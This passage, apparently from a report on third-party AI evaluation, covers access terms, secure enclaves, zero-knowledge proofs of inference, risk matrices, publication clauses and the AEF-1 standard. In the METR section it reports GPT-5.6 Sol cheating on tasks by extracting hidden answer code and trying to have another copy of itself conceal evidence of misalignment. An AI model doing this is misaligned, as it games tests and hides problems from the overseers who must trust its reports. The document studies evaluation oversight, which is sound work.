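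| The developer adds or changes a setting, such as how long the model reasons | Results change for no visible reason | **Notice:** the developer lists all settings at the start, gives five working days' warning of changes, and allows repeat tests |
| The rate limit is too low | The evaluator misses rare failures | **Quota:** at least 3/p queries for the rarest failure that matters, plus an allowance for repeats |
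| The deadline is short, or errors use up the time | The evaluator can't design new tests or repeat failed ones | **Duration:** at least 20 business days, not counting days when the service doesn't work |

Substitution can make an evaluation more likely to miss a rare failure. Suppose the evaluator sends 30,000 queries to find a 1-in-10,000 failure, but a weaker version that never fails in this way answers a third of them without the evaluator's knowledge. Only 20,000 queries then test the right model, and the chance of seeing the failure drops from 95% to about 86%.

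Evaluators also have trouble checking whether the developer has kept its promise. Brundage and colleagues mention stampr-AI, an early tool for detecting changes in a model's "fingerprint", the statistical pattern of its answers. More simply, an evaluator could send the same 200 prompts every day and look for a sudden change in the answers. A change might be due to chance or a software error, so the contract should let the evaluator ask for the server records.

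Fixing the version creates a different problem before a launch, because the evaluator might test a version that is never released. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change considerably in 20 business days. The developer should therefore identify the version it releases, explain how it differs from the tested one, and allow time to repeat the most important tests. It should also keep the tested version available for a while after publication so that others can check the findings.

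These terms cost the developer money because it has to reserve computers for an old version of the model and assign staff to help. A quota of 30,000 short questions should be a small burden for a company that serves millions of requests a day. Cost is a much better reason to limit the test if each query starts an agent that works for several hours, and the parties may then have to test only for more common failures.

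Some tests need ordinary accounts instead of special access. A tester has to look like any other customer to find out whether a company notices someone splitting a cyberattack into harmless-looking requests across several accounts. Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment would undermine such a test, and that the tester may mainly need a safe harbour. An agreement that covers both kinds of test should provide a high-quota account for testing the model and let the evaluator open ordinary accounts that the monitoring staff don't know about.

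## Testing a model without disclosing trade secrets

A developer that gives an evaluator log-probabilities, a high quota or an unreleased model also reveals information that could help a competitor or an attacker, and the risk depends on the kind of access.

| What the developer may lose | Access that exposes it | Type of information |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the architecture | Many queries, especially with log-probabilities | Trade secret |
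| Abilities that a rival copies by training on outputs | Many ordinary queries; chains of thought help | Usually protected by contract, since customers also see outputs |
| Training data the model has memorised | Ordinary queries | Sometimes personal data |
| System prompt | Configuration files, or a successful jailbreak | Trade secret; help for attackers |
| Unreleased plans | Early versions and internal test results | Trade secret |
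| Filter thresholds and known weaknesses | Safety documentation | Help for attackers |
| Weights | Direct access to the files | Trade secret; help for attackers |

Some of these losses have already happened. In 2023, Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model then appeared on a public file-sharing network. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used automated queries to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the London defence think tank RUSI.

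Trade secrets, personal data and information that helps attackers need different kinds of protection. A confidentiality agreement suits trade secrets, many of which stop being secret on their own, as a launch date does after the launch.

A confidentiality agreement between the developer and the evaluator protects personal data much less than it protects trade secrets. It doesn't give either party the right to share medical questions that a customer has typed into a chatbot. The developer should remove the personal details, use invented records, or let a program count the relevant cases without anyone reading them.

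Information that helps attackers should normally stay secret only until the developer has fixed the flaw, as under coordinated disclosure. Model weights are an exception because no one can undo a theft. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that companies guard weights because training costs tens of millions of dollars and thieves could misuse them.

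### Seven protections and how they fail

| Protection | What goes in | What comes out | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured research API | Prompts and requests for permitted measurements | Answers and listed internal information | Many queries together can reveal the design; the developer can read the prompts |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted model, questions and test code | Results that both sides have agreed to release | Faulty hardware or uninspected code can leak data |
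| Supervised device on site | Evaluators, who leave their own computers outside | Notes that the developer has checked | Evaluators can't use their usual tools, and the supervisor sees their tests |
| Clean room, an isolated workspace for sensitive files | Documents, logs or code | Approved summaries and counts | The developer may leave out important files; people remember what they read |
| Limits on time and queries | A quota and an expiry date | Ordinary test results | The test misses rare failures; a thief can use several accounts |
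| Vetted staff | Named people who have passed checks | Ordinary test results | Honest people make mistakes; strict vetting excludes outsiders |
| Results without records | Full records, which only the evaluator sees | Rates and conclusions | Readers can't check the analysis; figures for tiny groups can identify people |

These protections work best together. For example, evaluators could read incident logs in a clean room and take out only counts of ten or more, so that no figure identifies a single customer.

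*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists clean rooms and limits on time and queries among the options for a company's own auditors. Gomez and colleagues find that technical information makes an audit more reliable but increases the security risk. In-house auditors reduce that risk but are less independent than outsiders.

Limiting the scope of a test also protects secrets, but it can stop evaluators from following an unexpected lead. The researchers who went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal and colleagues.

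### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. In August 2026, Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, announced a test in which outsiders used an enclave to question one of its closed models without showing Google the questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

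1. One side starts the enclave, usually on a cloud company's computers. That side can switch it off but gets no other special power.
2. The chip uses a secret key to sign a hash, a short fingerprint of the software running inside. This signed statement is called an attestation. Both sides check that the hash matches the software they agreed to.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in the encrypted questions and the test code.
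4. Both sides approve the code. If one side hides part of its code, a tool checks that the hidden part uses only listed functions, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The non-profit evaluator AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had ever processed, taken from a safety test by the industry group MLCommons. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. According to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, published by the non-profit OpenMined, Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers. OpenMined wrote the software that managed the exchange.

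The test had two weaknesses, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. First, rewriting the model to use only open-source functions was too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some of the code couldn't be inspected. Second, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud company was also the developer that wasn't supposed to see the questions, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the design intends. Another company could host the enclave and check the attestation if the developer were willing to send its encrypted weights there.

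An earlier trial, in 2024, between Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used stand-ins for both the model and the test questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that the model was GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and the questions were five rows of a biology data set. The trial is therefore weaker evidence than some descriptions suggest. For example, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that Anthropic's weights stayed hidden from the institute, and the institute's biology questions from Anthropic. The trial took 28 minutes, of which the computers needed 71 seconds, so it mainly showed that the approval process was slow. Legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in 2026.

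Enclaves on ordinary processors are very slow. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in one, which produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. A graphics chip without an enclave ran the uncompressed model at 202 tokens a second and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which slow the work by less than 5%, according to Trask and colleagues.

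Model size remains a problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single chip, but the largest models need many. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that auditors may not learn enough about such a model from a trusted result from one chip. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

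An enclave can also limit the evidence an evaluator sees. The design by Schnabl and colleagues releases only one overall score, so an evaluator wouldn't notice if the scoring program had counted polite refusals as harmful answers. AVERI avoided this problem by reading the answers. However, both sides must approve new code, so an evaluator who notices something unusual may have to wait before investigating it.

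### Proving that customers get the tested model

An enclave can show which model the evaluator tested, but customers may get a different one. A provider could recognise test questions and send only those to a better model, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls benchmark evasion. According to *NanoZK* (2026), only contracts currently deter providers from swapping models.

Statistical checks help less with closed models than with open ones. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that replays a provider's answers on a trusted copy of the model. It can detect heavy compression of the weights after 300 tokens, but the tester needs the weights. Without them, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a tester can detect that the model has changed but can't identify which model it is.

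A zero-knowledge proof could solve this problem, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, explain how it works for language models. The developer first publishes the model's architecture A and a commitment Com(W), a code that fixes the weights W without revealing them. For a prompt x, it returns an answer y and a proof π. The evaluator's computer then runs:

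Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π) → accept or reject

The verifier accepts the proof only if some set of weights matches the commitment and makes the architecture produce output y from input x. If a customer later receives an answer with a valid proof for the same commitment, the same weights produced both that answer and y.

Gong and colleagues found that a provider can commit to a large model in which most of the weights do nothing, then run a much smaller one that gives the same answers. This cheats customers who pay for a large model, but it matters less to a safety evaluator, who mainly needs to know that the tested and served models behave identically.

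For evaluators, the bigger gap is that a proof covering only the weights can't show whether the developer has changed the system prompt or switched off a filter. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) extends the commitment to hidden prompts and to the rule for choosing each token, but its first version doesn't cover separate filters.

Researchers have tried such proofs on fairly large models, though always with compromises. zkLLM proved that a 13-billion-parameter model had produced a given answer, in under 15 minutes and without revealing the weights. *Sable* (2026) is at least 40 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because of better hardware, and works on a 32-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't hide the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handled a 70-billion-parameter model in a single run by checking only a sample of the model's layers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable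 Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework designed to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

Checks that require less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time required from 388 seconds to a few milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, but its proofs include some of the weights. Song's method leaves the developer's normal service unchanged and checks random samples of the computation afterwards. At its default setting, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth makes each proof require about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

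Developers are therefore unlikely to attach such a proof to every answer soon, but they could commit to a model's weights now and prove a few randomly chosen answers later. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the developer instead serve customers from enclaves, with each answer carrying an attestation that links it to the audited model. This would require no such proofs, but customers would have to trust the chip maker.

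### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The RUSI study by Hurel and colleagues maps the security risks of giving evaluators access to closed models. It draws on 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of AI companies. They took part in three online workshops between October and December 2025 or in individual consultations. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project.

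The matrix covers seven security risks and weaponisation, the harm that may follow from them. "Reconstruction" means learning enough about the training process to build a similar model. "Manipulation" means altering the model itself, for example by adding a backdoor. A high rating (H) means the access is a main route to the harm, medium (M) that it clearly helps, and low (L) that it contributes little. A dash means the study gives no rating.

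| Access | Model theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | M | L | – | H | M | L | M | M |
| Reading internals | H | M | – | M | M | H | M | – |
| Changing internals | M | – | H | H | H | M | M | H |
| Configuration | – | – | L | M | – | M | M | M |
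| Training data | – | H | M | L | M | H | M | – |
| Evaluation data | – | M | L | M | L | H | M | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | – | M | – | – | – | H |
| Computing infrastructure | M | L | M | L | M | M | H | H |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access and that queries and evaluation data carry the least risk overall. The first conclusion fits the ratings, but the second is doubtful because configuration is the only row without a high rating.

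The ratings also don't show how likely a loss is. The study calls them indicative, and most of its examples involve competitors, criminals or employees, not evaluators. The LLaMA weights leaked after Meta gave researchers access to them, but an API test doesn't require handing over weights. The high rating for jailbreaks through queries is a weak reason to refuse a red-teamer, because every paying customer can send queries too.

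The study recommends technical, procedural and contractual controls for most of the risks:

- **Theft:** enclaves, workspaces that block exports, reviews of session logs, and a duty to destroy data after the test.
- **Reconstruction:** interfaces limited to the agreed test, reviews of query patterns, and a ban on collecting outputs in order to copy the model.
- **Jailbreaks and weaponisation:** vetting, coordinated disclosure, and a duty to report dangerous abilities within a set number of hours.
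- **Stolen credentials and lasting access:** hardware security keys, and passwords that expire automatically.

The list has no entry for manipulation, the main danger of the riskiest kind of access. The closest control is fine-tuning in an isolated environment, which is listed under jailbreaks. Some controls also conflict with the evaluator's interests, because a developer that reviews session logs and query patterns will read the test questions.

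### Protecting the evaluator's questions

In an ordinary API test, the evaluator sends every question to the company whose model it is testing. If those questions end up in training data, the next model may score well because it has learned the answers. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. Some questions are also themselves dangerous, such as a government's questions about biological weapons.

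Under zero data retention, the developer deletes prompts and answers as soon as it has processed them. But its servers still have to read the text, and a copy may survive in an error log. The evaluator can't check from outside whether any copies remain. Deletion also makes it harder for the developer to spot misuse, so it may agree to zero retention only for testers it has vetted.

A no-training clause lets the developer keep the prompts for a stated purpose, such as investigating abuse, but not train on them. It should also forbid using the results to choose between versions of a model. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tried 27 private versions on a public leaderboard and published the best one. A company could do the same with an evaluator's test without training on its questions.

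In an escrow arrangement, a neutral third party keeps an encrypted copy of the questions, answers and scoring rules, and opens it only if the evaluator and developer disagree about the result. This stops the evaluator from quietly changing the test afterwards, and means it doesn't have to give the developer the whole test to settle a dispute. Escrow doesn't protect questions already sent through the API.

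Google's publications differ on how well such promises work. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that zero-logging and contracts "have long kept external test prompts confidential". The technical paper on the same pilot, which all three also signed, warns that these measures could fail to prevent accidental leaks. A company trying to keep its promises could still overlook a log file, for example.

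Evaluators can look for leaks by holding back some of their questions. Suppose a team randomly splits 1,000 questions in half and sends only the first half to the developer. A year later, it gives the developer's new model both halves. The model gets 92% of the first half right but only 78% of the second. The margin of error on that 14-point difference is about four points, so the first half has probably leaked. The check works only once, because the team has now sent the second half too.

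### Sample terms for one grey-box test

Suppose the university team wants to know why the benefits tool refers more foreign-born applicants for fraud checks. It asks the developer for log-probabilities and the raw chain of thought. The two sides could agree on these terms:

| Term | What it protects | What evidence it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The API returns log-probabilities only for "refer" and "do not refer". | Details of the architecture | The team can't see whether the model leans towards a third answer, such as asking for more documents. |
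| The team reads chains of thought in a clean room. It may take out counts and 40 excerpts, after the developer has removed secrets listed in Schedule A. | Reasoning that a competitor could use to train its own model | Outsiders can't check how the team classified the other texts. |
| The team may send 60,000 queries in 20 business days. Its keys then expire. | Abilities that someone could copy from outputs | The team may miss failures rarer than about 1 in 20,000. |
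| The team may train classifiers on outputs for this test only, and deletes them a year after its report. | The same abilities | After that year, nobody can repeat the analysis with the same classifiers. |
| Only four named researchers have access. For six months they may not help a competitor train models. | Knowledge of the developer's methods | Some of the best specialists may decline. |
| The team uses invented applications and gets no customer logs. | Personal data | The test can't show how large the gap is among real applicants. |
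| The developer deletes prompts and answers within 24 hours, and doesn't use them to train, adjust or choose models. | The team's questions | The developer can't check a disputed answer in its own logs. |
| An escrow agent holds an encrypted copy of the prompts, answers and version numbers. | The team's questions and the developer's outputs | The public can't inspect the records, but the parties can settle disputes. |
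| The developer confirms in writing that the tested and public versions have the same weights, system prompt and filters. The team may compare them through an ordinary account. | The weights, which the developer doesn't have to show | A written promise and similar answers are weaker evidence than a cryptographic proof. |
| Only the items in Schedule A are confidential, and nothing that an ordinary customer could discover may be on that list. | The secrets the developer has named | The team can't publish those items. |

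The clean-room term weakens the evidence the most, because the team's explanation of the gap may depend on thousands of texts that nobody else can read. The developer could reduce this problem by letting a second team classify a random sample of 300 of the texts. The agreement would also need a separate clause on who approves publication.

### Do developers claim secrecy too broadly?

Critics of the companies can argue that a developer may set conditions on a test to protect its trade secrets but should seldom refuse one, because the law already allows it to share those secrets in confidence. The enclave pilot strengthens this argument, since Google let outsiders test a closed model without giving them its weights.

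Developers can reply that a confidentiality agreement does not protect against a thief who breaks into the evaluator's computers. A small non-profit may have much weaker security than the company it tests. Hurel and colleagues add that access that seems harmless can help an attacker do something more serious. For example, a system prompt may reveal which tools a model can use, and a test report may describe a weakness in one of them.

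Those risks don't justify withholding details that are useless to a thief, such as the name of the version tested. The UK government's 2025 plan for AI assurance, which the RUSI study cites, also found that secrecy was not the only obstacle, because companies had no established way of giving evaluators the information they needed. A company without such a process may find it easier to call everything confidential than to decide what it can share.

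A developer that refuses access should therefore have to name the item it wants to protect, describe the harm that disclosure would cause, and explain why none of the seven protections would prevent it. The risk that filter thresholds would help attackers may justify leaving them out of a published report, but not withholding them from a vetted evaluator in a clean room. If the two sides still disagree, someone other than the developer should decide, such as an arbitrator named in the contract or a regulator with a legal duty of secrecy.

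## Confidentiality and publication clauses in evaluation agreements

If the university team gets the access it asked for and traces the gap in fraud referrals to the developer's model, the publication clause in its agreement determines whether it can tell anyone else. Such agreements are usually secret, but in November 2025 OpenAI published illustrative excerpts from its contracts with outside organisations that test its models before release.

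The "Supplier" in these excerpts is the evaluator, not the company under scrutiny.

### What OpenAI's evaluators agree to

The publication clause lets evaluators use their work for research, academic publication and teaching, provided the use isn't commercial. They must first submit the text to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit the review to those grounds, set a deadline or require OpenAI to give reasons. On this wording, OpenAI could refuse a report because it was embarrassing, or never answer. The full contracts may contain limits that OpenAI didn't publish, and a court might expect it to act in good faith.

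The definition of "Confidential Information" is very broad. It covers the terms of the agreement, the evaluator's own work product, unreleased models and their outputs, and anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business or technology during the work. If an evaluator got an unreleased model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the answer would be OpenAI's confidential information, even if nobody at OpenAI had seen it.

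A model is "non-public" if OpenAI hasn't released it by the proposed publication date. The definition includes individual "versions and snapshots", so launching a model doesn't make every tested version public. For example, a helpful-only version stays non-public if customers never get it.

Because the terms are confidential too, an evaluator needs OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI had to approve the report.

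One excerpt is less restrictive. It probably comes from a different contract, since it calls the two sides "Disclosing Party" and "Receiving Party". It lets researchers publish non-commercial results from the publicly available version without approval. The duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, where it lasts as long as they remain secret.

If OpenAI told an evaluator in March 2026 that it had delayed a launch, the evaluator could reveal this two years later, in March 2028. An unpublished training method would probably stay confidential much longer. Internal error rates are harder to classify, and an evaluator that published them after two years would risk a lawsuit over whether they were a trade secret. It is also unclear when the two years start for results that the evaluator produced itself, because nobody disclosed those results to it. By the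 time the two years end, customers will probably have moved to a newer model.

The same excerpt allows disclosures required by law or court order, if the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. It has no exception for volunteering information to a regulator. An evaluator with an alarming result might therefore have to wait until it was legally required to disclose it, unless another law protected voluntary disclosure.

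### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it had carried out under a "standard NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Lawyers can check a report for secrets, but communications staff also look after the company's reputation, so readers have reason to ask what changed during the review.

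OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and answers to questions about the company's internal practices. METR reported publicly that the model cheated on METR's software tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested using the same standard agent software.

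The cheating also undermined the main measurement, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR estimated 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and did not consider any of its figures robust. METR also reported incidents, shared by OpenAI, in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

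METR states that it didn't change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of OpenAI's review, and made no other changes it considered problematic. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and intellectual property. METR could also freely publish any part that relied only on information that had become public.

However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and several of METR's important conclusions did. METR thought OpenAI would probably notice worse misalignment, partly because the company had found and shared those internal incidents. METR also relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores when it judged that the model wasn't far ahead of others. If the same kind of information had pointed to a serious danger, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion. METR warns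 readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

The case is good evidence that OpenAI will allow some criticism to be published, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle a finding that threatened a launch. OpenAI also names earlier reports published after its review, including METR's on GPT-5 and one by the evaluator Apollo Research on the o1 model, but it doesn't disclose how many reports it refused or how many evaluators gave up.

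### How much control each kind of clause leaves the developer

The table ranks publication clauses from the most control for the developer to the least.

| Clause | What the developer can do | What a favourable report means | What silence may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Stop a report for any reason, or demand changes in return for approval | The evaluator may have softened it, and critical reports may be missing | The developer blocked a report |
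| Approval for accuracy and confidentiality | Hold a report back until satisfied on those two points | The conclusions are probably the evaluator's own, but some evidence may be missing | The two sides are still arguing about facts or secrets |
| Limited redaction | Remove specified information | The conclusions are the evaluator's own, but readers may be unable to check them | The evaluator didn't finish or chose not to publish |
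| Notice only | Read the report early and comment | The developer had no contractual power over the text, but the evaluator may have been cautious to keep its access | The evaluator didn't finish or chose not to publish, unless the developer could withdraw from the test |

A missing report is never good evidence that a model is safe, but it can be evidence of a problem if the developer can veto publication. Suppose evaluators test 100 models and find serious problems in 30. Lack of time or money stops one report in ten, regardless of the findings. If developers can't block reports, readers see 63 favourable reports and 27 critical ones, and three of the ten missing reports are critical.

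If the developers have a veto and block 18 of the 27 critical reports, the share of published reports that are favourable rises from 70% to 88%. Of the 28 missing reports, 21 (75%) are now critical. Each favourable report may be accurate, but together they make the models look safer than they are.

Outsiders can draw conclusions from a missing report only if they know that a test took place, and evaluators often keep that secret. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR tells only the researchers directly involved which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This secrecy protects launch plans, but the parties could still announce the evaluation once the model is public, whatever the result.

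Agreements often combine several kinds of clause. The GPT-5.6 Sol agreement gave OpenAI a veto over some conclusions, but under the informal understanding, OpenAI would only check for confidential information. A few months earlier, OpenAI had accepted much weaker rights over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four companies could veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments.

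The companies still had considerable influence. Each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only where it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave the project without any public mention if it had not yet approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether any company besides the four named joined and then left.

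METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment, which is normal care. But METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which no publication clause would have prevented. This is a bigger loss, because a regulator may want to know whose safeguards are weakest.

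A redaction right can leave an evaluator's criticism intact while making it hard for anyone to check, as METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the removed material. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

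### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025, two weeks after OpenAI published its excerpts. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. AEF-1 comes with a checklist that evaluators can complete for each evaluation.

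*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises AEF-1 as requiring at least open-ended queries and ideally access to the model's internals. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests. OpenAI has given some evaluators more than ordinary query access, including versions with fewer safeguards. But its published clauses don't promise any particular access, so an evaluation could meet the standard without the evaluator having a right to the same conditions for the next model.

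Section 2.2 of AEF-1, on independence, requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator should also control the scope of the test, the methods and the presentation of the results. OpenAI lets outside teams use their own methods in what it calls independent evaluations, but its right of approval is harder to reconcile with the evaluator's control over presentation. An evaluation could still meet the requirement if OpenAI only removed secrets, as METR describes, but not if OpenAI insisted on a milder conclusion, and the published clause would allow either.

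A ban on financial control doesn't rule out payment. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors and promises that payment never depends on the results. This promise satisfies a separate condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. OpenAI makes the promise in its public explanation but not in the contract clauses it published.

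Free use of a model can also create dependence, because an evaluator that refuses fees may still be unable to afford its tests without the developer's help. METR hasn't accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free model access. OpenAI counts API credits as compensation.

The Forum's open letter goes beyond control over presentation and calls for "full editorial control" and transparency about the evaluator's access and the terms of the evaluation. OpenAI's excerpts fall short on both, because OpenAI must approve the text and the terms are confidential. The letter was written for embedded assessments, but readers of a report on an API test have just as much need to know who approved the text. METR's note about the review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report shows that OpenAI can accept such openness.

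Section 2.4 of AEF-1 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. An evaluator under OpenAI's terms might need permission to reveal its fee, one of the first things a reader would want to know. Requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. Transluce's policy, written to meet this requirement, allows it to warn other developers whose models may have the same weakness. Under OpenAI's terms, however, Transluce would need written permission to pass on a weakness it found in an unreleased model, and without that permission it could not give the warning its policy allows.

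### Criticism and adoption of AEF-1

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's rules on conflicts of interest are full of loopholes. The checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It does not specifically ask about people who left the company last month or are negotiating for a job there. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

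One evaluator on METR's Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own report for this, so readers could learn about the talks there. He also describes a former OpenAI employee who worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, but that report's checklist doesn't include the earlier job.

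His criticism is stronger against the checklist than against the standard as a whole, because the general duty to disclose potential conflicts could easily cover a job offer. But evaluators under time pressure will tend to answer only the checklist's questions. The Forum could fix this by adding a question about the previous four years and pending offers.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. METR's account of its own caution supports him. Adan and colleagues similarly found, in a study of 12 African evaluation projects, that teams that designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding and model access behind it were never more than partly independent. A team that is free to publish one report may still be unable to repeat the test on the next model.

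Adoption so far is clearest among evaluators. METR has used the checklist, and Transluce has written its disclosure policy to fit the standard. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, Transluce, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI among the Forum's eight founding members and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman says the Forum now has 12 members and objects that many have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and former jobs.

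Membership doesn't prove that an organisation meets AEF-1 in every evaluation. Evaluators also can't adopt the whole standard on their own, because OpenAI and other developers control several of the conditions, such as access and approval. Evaluators can decline work that doesn't meet the standard, but the developer may then choose a less demanding evaluator.

### The industry's case for review

In a report on its members' approach to third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, wants assessors to sign confidentiality agreements, follow strict rules for handling data and receive only the minimum information necessary. The aim is to protect trade secrets and keep details of safeguards from attackers.

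The report also gives reasons to check an evaluator's work. Methods vary in quality, few people have both the technical and subject knowledge needed, and the field lacks technical standards. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the choice of method can matter. A newspaper that reported 270 hours without mentioning the cheating would have badly misled its readers, and OpenAI could reasonably have objected.

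These are strong arguments for letting the developer read a report early, but the Frontier Model Forum doesn't argue for a right to approve publication. OpenAI makes that argument, presenting approval as the way to ensure accuracy and confidentiality.

Evaluators accept part of this argument. METR thinks developers should be able to share technical details in confidence, and considers it "very reasonable" for them to check reports for accidental leaks. Without that assurance, companies might share less. But evaluators object to developers having a say over conclusions, so the Forum's open letter asks for full editorial control.

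The evaluators have the better argument. A developer does not need the power to stop a report to correct mistakes or protect a secret, because it can comment on a draft, as the four companies did before the *Frontier Risk Report*, and remove the secret. The threat that companies will refuse to cooperate does not seem decisive either, since those four companies, including OpenAI, shared non-public information without a veto over the final report. However, they could leave silently, which may have made the terms easier to accept.

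Some reports may make no sense once the secrets are removed. The evaluator can then still publish its conclusion and explain that readers can't see the evidence. This is less useful than a full report but much better than publishing nothing.

### A publication clause for the university team

The agreement for the benefits-tool test already limits confidentiality to the items in Schedule A. A matching publication clause could read:

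> (1) The evaluator shall send the developer its report 15 working days before publication. (2) Within ten working days, the developer may point out factual errors and require the removal of items listed in Schedule A. It may not otherwise change, delay or stop the report. (3) The evaluator decides whether to correct an alleged error. If it declines, it shall publish the developer's reply of up to 1,000 words with the report. (4) The evaluator shall mark every removal in the report and state whether any conclusion depends on the removed material. (5) If the parties disagree about a removal, the arbitrator named in this agreement shall decide. The evaluator may publish the rest of the report in the meantime. (6) The evaluator may withhold details of a security vulnerability for up to 60 days while the developer fixes it. (7) Either party may disclose this clause, the evaluator's funding and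 the fact that the evaluation took place. If no report appears, either party may explain why.

Suppose Schedule A protects the developer's system prompt, and the team finds that an instruction in it makes the model treat foreign documents as suspect. The team could publish the six-point gap and its cause, but not the instruction's exact wording. The developer could reply that it has since changed the instruction. Readers would know that the explanation depended on wording they had not seen.

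The developer takes some risk under these terms, because a competitor might guess the instruction from the description. The developer could reduce that risk by defining the items in Schedule A more carefully before the test, when neither side knows the result.

A publication clause can't stop the developer from refusing to work with the evaluation team again. An agreement that covered the next three versions of the model would help, because the developer would have to commit to future access before it saw the first report.

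## Evaluators working inside AI companies

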